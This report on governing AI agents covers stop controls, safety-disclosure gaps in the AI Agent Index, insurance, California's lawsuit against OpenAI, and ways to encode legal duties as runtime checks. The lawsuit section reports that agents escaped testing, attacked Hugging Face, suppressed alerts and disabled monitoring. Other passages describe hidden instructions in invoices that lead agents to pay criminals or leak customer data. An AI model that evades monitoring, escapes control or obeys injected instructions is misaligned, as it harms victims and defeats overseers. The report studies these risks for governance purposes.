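Some of the documented stop controls are crude. On certain business platforms, users can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A company with a faulty refund agent would have to halt its procurement agent too, which gives staff a reason to hesitate before using the control. Users of Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, cannot easily intervene between giving it a task and getting the result.

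Business platforms also leave much of the work to their customers. Seven of the 13 describe guardrails that a customer can set up, but no sandboxing or containment. The platform and the customer each build part of the finished agent, and Staufer and colleagues point out that neither can fully inspect the other's part.

### Why is silence not proof of absence?

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 entries on safety. They mark such entries "None found", and write "None" only when they have confirmed that something is absent. The share with no public information was higher for business platforms (66%) than for chat assistants (44%), which may be partly because business platforms can share security details privately with their customers.

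HubSpot, a business software company, reports that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it has published neither the method nor the results, so readers can't tell whether the agents passed. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

A documented control may also be missing in practice. Staufer and colleagues did not test whether the controls worked. Breeze agents, for example, ask for approval by default, but those that start automatically when data changes can act without approval.

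In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer describes a widening gap between deploying agents and evaluating their safety. The Index is good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that it is widening, because the researchers substantially changed their selection rules and fields after the 2024 edition. Some entries are also out of date. For instance, Claude Code's auto mode had become the usual default by November 2026.

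### How many organisations use the controls?

Surveys can cover the internal agents that the Index leaves out, but adoption surveys do not measure control. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, conducted in June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The 62% also includes both companies running a single trial and companies whose agents make payments all day, and it does not distinguish agents with a gate from those without one.

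A manager could truthfully answer yes to every question in the second column below even if the company had little control over its agents. The questions in the third column would be more informative.

| Subject | Easy to answer yes | More informative |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Do you keep a list of your agents? | How many agents did your last search find that were not on the list? |
| Identity | Do your agents have identities? | What share of your agents use a person's password or key? |
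| Checks before actions | Do your agents have guardrails? | What share of agents' payments pass through software that can refuse them? |
| Shutdown | Can you stop an agent? | When did you last test this, and how long did the agent keep its access? |

The results of even a well-worded survey depend on who answers it. A chief executive may know the policy without knowing which gateway is still in log-only mode, as a security engineer would.

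### Who has a reason to check?

Several groups have a reason to find out whether an agent's controls work, but each has a limited view.

| Who | Reason to check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | They enforce the law | They often start after something has gone wrong |
| Auditors | Companies pay them for a certificate | The client largely decides which agent they examine |
| Insurers | They pay for losses | They can refuse to cover AI instead of inspecting it |
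| Customers | An agent's mistake may cost them money | They may have no right to inspect a vendor's systems |
| Courts | They decide who pays for harm | They act only when someone sues |

Regulators can demand information that a company has not published. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If so, OpenAI's public disclosures left out about two-thirds of them. EU regulators will have more to enforce once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027.

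Customers can turn voluntary advice into an obligation by writing it into a contract. A company buying a procurement agent could require that software hold every order above €5,000, that the vendor be able to cut off the agent's access within five minutes, and that the customer be allowed to test both. The company should also ask for notice before the vendor changes the model or adds a tool. A clause that requires only "appropriate safeguards" would leave the two sides to argue about its meaning after a loss.

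### Will insurers demand runtime controls?

Insurers could check these controls effectively because they lose money when a control fails. A fire insurer can make sprinklers a condition of cover, and a cyber insurer could require a gate on payments. But insurers can also exclude AI from their policies, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that such exclusions are spreading through US general and professional liability policies.

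If an insurance policy covers losses caused by an agent only on condition that a gate was working, the company has a reason to install the gate and keep evidence that it works. If the policy excludes all such losses, the gate doesn't affect the cover and the insurer won't check it, though the company still has its own money at stake.

John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach than broad AI exclusions, which he warns could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If a criminal hides an instruction in an invoice and an agent pays it, the loss could count as a hack, a fraud or an AI error. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers, after years of defining what counts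 as a hack, now face new questions about agents.

Insurers also need evidence to set a price. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to provide evidence to underwriters, so she benefits if they believe they lack it. Her point is still plausible, given how little developers publish about safety tests.

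Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million, plans to combine insurance with runtime control. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it wants to monitor every agent a client runs, block harmful calls before they execute, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Such an insurer could observe the calls itself instead of relying on a questionnaire. It would also have a reason to block too much, since the client bears most of the cost when a legitimate order is blocked.

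Insurance also has an upper limit. Insurers can price a small loss, such as a mistaken €18,000 laptop order, much more easily than a catastrophic one. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites this warning in a case that four non-profit groups have brought against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

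### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and its wider testing practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws
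- deliberately removed safeguards that it builds into its public models
- missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped
- broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure and monitored

The parties may disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. But an internal alert prompted OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. Resolving this discrepancy would help show whether OpenAI's monitoring failed or worked too late.

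California's claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state is not suing for negligence. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint, the alleged unfair practices include developing highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk. The fraud claims cover both OpenAI's statements about safety and the agents' use of stolen or false credentials.

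The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end these practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting every misleading statement separately could produce a much larger sum, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more.

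OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta points to OpenAI's own October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

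The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven. On 22 November, Bonta was still explaining in a newsletter why he had sued, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubts that the case can move fast enough to matter unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies before trial.

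Other states have sued too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight separate but coordinated suits announced on 14 October. Vinyas notes that most of the other states' suits treat the incidents mainly as a deception of ChatGPT users, whereas California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public as the victims. Some of the other states also request stronger remedies, such as an order to stop developing new models until a third party has verified the guardrails, which would make an outside check a legal requirement.

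### Can ignoring a voluntary standard be negligent?

Someone suing for negligence generally has to show that a company owed them a duty of care, took less care than it reasonably should have, and caused harm as a result. California's allegations about foreseeable harm and missed warnings could support a victim's negligence claim. Private claimants have already sued OpenAI for negligence over its chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who alleges that OpenAI failed to restrict a dangerous user after she reported him.

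A voluntary standard can serve as evidence of reasonable care in such a case. Suppose a hidden instruction causes a company's agent to email its customers' records to a criminal. The customers' lawyer could show that six government agencies had recommended a human checkpoint for traffic leaving the network, and that the company's own software offered a gate that nobody had switched on. The company could answer that the advice was optional and that it had chosen another reasonable safeguard. A court would then have to weigh the two arguments.

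The six agencies published their guidance in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so a claimant could cite it as advice available at the time. The practices NIST and its partners published in October came too late to show what OpenAI should have known in July.

Pusateri's point that every major lab has the same problem could help OpenAI in a negligence case, because courts consider what other companies do, but it would not settle the matter. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though tug owners did not generally supply them.

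A company's own documents can also become evidence. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* discusses a case against OpenAI in which the company may rely on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content from others. The article argues that OpenAI's system card weakens this defence, because a company that describes in detail how it shapes a model's output cannot easily claim to be neutral. OpenAI's lawyers could respond that the card warned people about the risks.

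Such arguments could discourage developers from publishing safety information, which would leave more gaps in the AI Agent Index. But withholding this information gives them only limited protection, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal policies, alerts and logs.

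## Which duties can become runtime rules, and which still need documents?

Software can hold an €18,000 laptop order because the request includes the amount. But no single request shows whether the agent treats small suppliers fairly over a year, or whether the company should have deployed it at all. Koch proposes a method for sorting out which duties can become runtime rules before anyone writes one.

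### From a written objective to an enforced rule

The method assigns each duty to one or more of four layers:

- Governance objectives: the aim, its owner, and any thresholds and exceptions
- Design: the tools, credentials and data the agent gets
- Runtime: checks, approvals and containment while the agent works
- Assurance: logs, audits and reviews of incidents

Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person, whichever layer they arise in.

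One requirement in Koch's procurement case is that only approved suppliers may receive purchase orders. Koch rewrites it as a *control tuple*, a list of seven items that make the rule specific enough to inspect.

| Item | What it specifies | In the supplier rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The procurement agent |
| x | The type of action | Creating a purchase order |
| r | What the action affects | The supplier's record |
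| φ | The condition | The supplier is on the approved list |
| δ | The decision | Allow or deny |
| ε | The evidence | A signed record of the decision |
| o | The accountable owner | The procurement department |

When the agent proposes the laptop order, the software looks up the supplier's ID and blocks the order if the ID is not on the list. Koch would also limit the supplier directory the agent can search, so that the agent rarely proposes a forbidden supplier.

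A duty can fit this format and still be a poor runtime rule. Under Koch's test, a duty is better suited to runtime enforcement if software can observe everything it needs before the action, the rule gives a clear answer, and checking afterwards would be too late. A duty is less suitable if it calls for social or ethical judgement, if people can easily correct mistakes later, or if a log would not show clearly what happened. Similarly, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who found that only prescriptive rules in legislation translate readily into code.

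The supplier rule and the €5,000 approval rule pass easily. Koch rates two other requirements slightly lower. Limiting the agent to the systems it needs depends largely on which credentials the company issues in advance. Making every action replayable requires logging during the task and review afterwards. The requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" fails because nobody can safely reduce it to an exact check on one order. Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review.

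Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards, not their full text, and has not tested the method on a real agent. The criteria have no weights, so two reviewers could place the same duty in different layers. The table applies the test to five common duties.

| Duty | Can software observe what it needs? | Is the rule exact? | Is afterwards too late? | Main place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Yes | Yes | Often | Runtime |
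| No personal data sent outside | Yes, if the data has labels | Mostly | Yes | Runtime |
| Meaningful human oversight | Only whether someone approved in time | Partly | Often | Runtime and documents |
| Fairness across groups | Not from one case | Only once someone picks a measure | For the people already refused | Audits, with runtime monitoring |
| Justified purpose | No | No | Yes, the decision comes before launch | Documents |

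### Spending limits and personal data

A spending limit doesn't need sophisticated software. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) simulated 50 runs of 1,000 purchase orders, with an agent rewarded for spending as much as possible. Orders above €50,000 needed approval. When software checked orders only afterwards, about 27 per run broke the rule. All three designs that checked orders in advance, including a simple if-then rule, stopped every violation. In these runs, the check always worked. When Besanson made it miss 10% of violations and fail to run 5% of the time, about four forbidden orders per run got through.

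Someone still has to choose the limit. Koch's example uses €5,000 and Besanson's uses €50,000, and neither figure comes from a standard.

A ban on sending personal data outside the organisation also works well as a runtime rule, because software can intercept a message before it leaves and nobody can reliably recall it afterwards. It is harder to tell whether the message contains personal data. Kaptein and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each outgoing message according to the most sensitive data the agent has read. If a company grades data from 0 to 4 and the agent has read something at level 3, any message to an outsider scores 0.75. This method still works if the agent has reworded the data, but it gives a harmless thank-you note the same score.

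Most companies also need exceptions, for example to answer a court order. Joshi and colleagues let an agent export regulated data only with a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy, similar to the treasury approval in their payments example. Software can check who issued the credential, but a person has to decide whether the export is justified and should record why.

### Human oversight

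Besanson also shows how part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, could become a rule. Orders of €50,000 or more wait up to 600 seconds for a manager to respond, and the software refuses the order if nobody does. The code is easy to write once a company has settled on those numbers, but it is harder to decide whether this arrangement amounts to effective oversight, which Besanson leaves to the company and its lawyers.

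The rule also depends on staffing. Two managers who take six minutes per request can handle 20 an hour. By the standard queueing formula Besanson uses, the average wait is about one minute if eight requests arrive each hour, but about 26 minutes if 18 arrive. At the higher rate, software with a ten-minute limit would refuse many orders only because nobody had time to look at them. A company can measure these delays and either hire more reviewers or send them fewer requests.

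Software is much less able to tell whether a reviewer is competent. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the bank Santander's AI lab, points out that a credit analyst who has not made a lending decision for years cannot meaningfully review an agent's decisions. The paper recommends measuring reviewers' skills before automating the work, giving them regular practice on realistic cases and recertifying them. A gate could refuse approvals from anyone whose certificate has expired, but how well the certificate shows competence depends on the training and tests behind it.

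### Fairness across groups

Every decision can pass a fairness check while the overall result is unfair. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 credit-scoring components and two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. One group had short credit records, so the estimates for its members were less certain. The local check required that applicants with the same score get the same decision, and every component always passed. The gap in approval rates between the groups still grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

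The gap arose because the components subtracted a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose a bank lends at scores of 0.50 or more, the penalty is 0.4 times the uncertainty, and two applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.70.

| Applicant | Uncertainty | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit record | 0.30 | 0.58 | Loan |
| Short credit record | 0.65 | 0.44 | Refusal |

In the simulation, the components gradually became more cautious, which increased the penalty and widened the gap. When software monitored the gap across all decisions and restricted the most cautious components, the gap stayed at about 5 points. The monitor had perfect information, which a bank would not have. The simulation does not estimate real lending.

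Some researchers have enforced group fairness at runtime, which is the best evidence against Koch's low rating for fairness. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes software that sometimes reverses individual decisions, and does so more often as the running result moves away from a target. In tests on three standard datasets about income, credit and reoffending, the final gap between groups averaged 2.6 percentage points, after the software had reversed about 25 decisions in a sequence of 500 people.

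This works only over many cases. If the target is to accept 60% to 70% of applicants, it cannot be met after four decisions, because the nearest possible rates are 50% and 75%. Cano and colleagues therefore let the operator choose how many decisions to allow before the target applies, and describe that choice as partly a value judgement. The software also needs to know each person's group, as the earlier *Fairness Shields* (2024) states. If the software changed an applicant's approval to a refusal, that applicant could reasonably complain of being judged by group membership.

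Software can enforce a fairness measure once someone has chosen it, but the choice needs a written justification that a court or an auditor can examine. Decisions that meet the measure could still be unlawful. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) argues that EU non-discrimination law depends too much on context and judges' interpretation to automate.

### Is the system's purpose justified?

Before an agent makes its first tool call, a company has already decided whether to let it rank job applicants. Kaptein and colleagues propose a rule that blocks an agent from starting if it has no documented purpose, risk classification or owner. The rule checks only that the fields are filled in, so an agent whose purpose is "improve efficiency" would pass.

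*Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that software could check whether an argument covers every factor a legal balancing test requires, even though the test may have no single correct formal version. For example, an assessment tool could reject a form that does not mention the people affected. A person would still have to judge whether the benefits to the company justify the risk to those people.

### What rules and documents need from each other

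Documents often supply the numbers in a rule. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the AI Act's demand for an "appropriate" level of robustness into a minimum pass rate on a set of attacks. The system must meet the provider's documented rate minus a permitted drop, or an outside minimum if that is higher. If the documented rate is 95%, the permitted drop is 3 points and the outside minimum is 90%, then the required pass rate is 92%. The outside minimum is important because it limits how far a provider could lower the requirement by documenting a lower rate.

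Rules also need documented owners. Joshi and colleagues describe how financial companies gradually relax an agent's approval requirements and end up governing an agent with wide authority as if it were still a cautious trial. The product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and compliance staff own the policy, so nobody can reconstruct who allowed a disputed action. Besanson recommends that every rule have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a history of changes.

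Records from a running system can show that a document is wrong. Paul and Nandy examined an advisory chatbot whose operator rebuilt its document collection every week. Over six weeks, the share of test questions on which the chatbot made things up rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, but nobody updated its factsheet. Their automated checks flagged the first rebuild. Across the whole chatbot, the checks found the same eight problems as a manual audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. Paul and Nandy tested their own tool on only two systems, and it can find only the kinds of problem that someone has written a check for.

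A company could use its logs the same way for the laptop orders. If the policy requires a manager to approve every order above €5,000, but the log shows 40 such orders and only 31 approvals, actual practice doesn't match the policy.

### Who sees the value judgements?

Critics object that turning duties into code gives decisions about values to people nobody chose to make them. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) warns that this practice lets software developers build their own interpretation of the law into their systems. The applicant with the short credit record would probably never learn that a configuration file set the penalty at 0.4. Publishing the file might not help much, because far more people can read text than code, as *When logic lays down the law* (2018) notes.

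Interpretations of the same law differ widely. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. The choice of interpretation can also change outcomes. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites work in which competing readings of Italy's electoral law produced different sets of elected deputies from the same 2022 data.

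Defenders of machine-readable rules can reply that prose hides value judgements too. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that such assumptions often stay implicit in both fairness measures and the reasoning of the EU's highest court. A coded rule at least gives an auditor something exact to test, unlike a policy that calls for "appropriate caution". If an auditor changed the penalty from 0.4 to 0.2, the applicant with the short record would score 0.57 and get the loan. The auditor could repeat this for every past applicant and count how many refusals depend on the penalty.

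Exact rules also make disagreements easier to find. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared different encodings of ten legal provisions and selected 148 representative cases for experts to examine. One case depended on an exception to the AI Act's ban on certain biometric systems, which the European Commission and some civil-society groups interpret differently. Another showed that an encoding had mistakenly treated a rule about the burden of proof as an extra requirement.

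Reading the code is a weaker check than running it. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for law, describes a test in which lawyers took a two-hour course and then read code containing a planted bug. Seven lawyers said they could certify whether the code matched the law, but only two of those seven found the bug, so an auditor who relied on the other five would have missed it. The lawyers were French and unfamiliar with the US tax law involved, and the paper describes the result as encouraging.

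The reply is therefore convincing for auditors who have the file and can test it, but does little for the applicant, who has no file and can't run tests. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose channels through which affected communities could contest a bank's rules, though the bank would keep the power to change them. A company could also publish a plain-language version of each rule that affects outsiders, with the threshold, the reason for it and a person they can appeal to. It may need to keep some thresholds secret, such as those for detecting fraud, but could still let an independent auditor test them.
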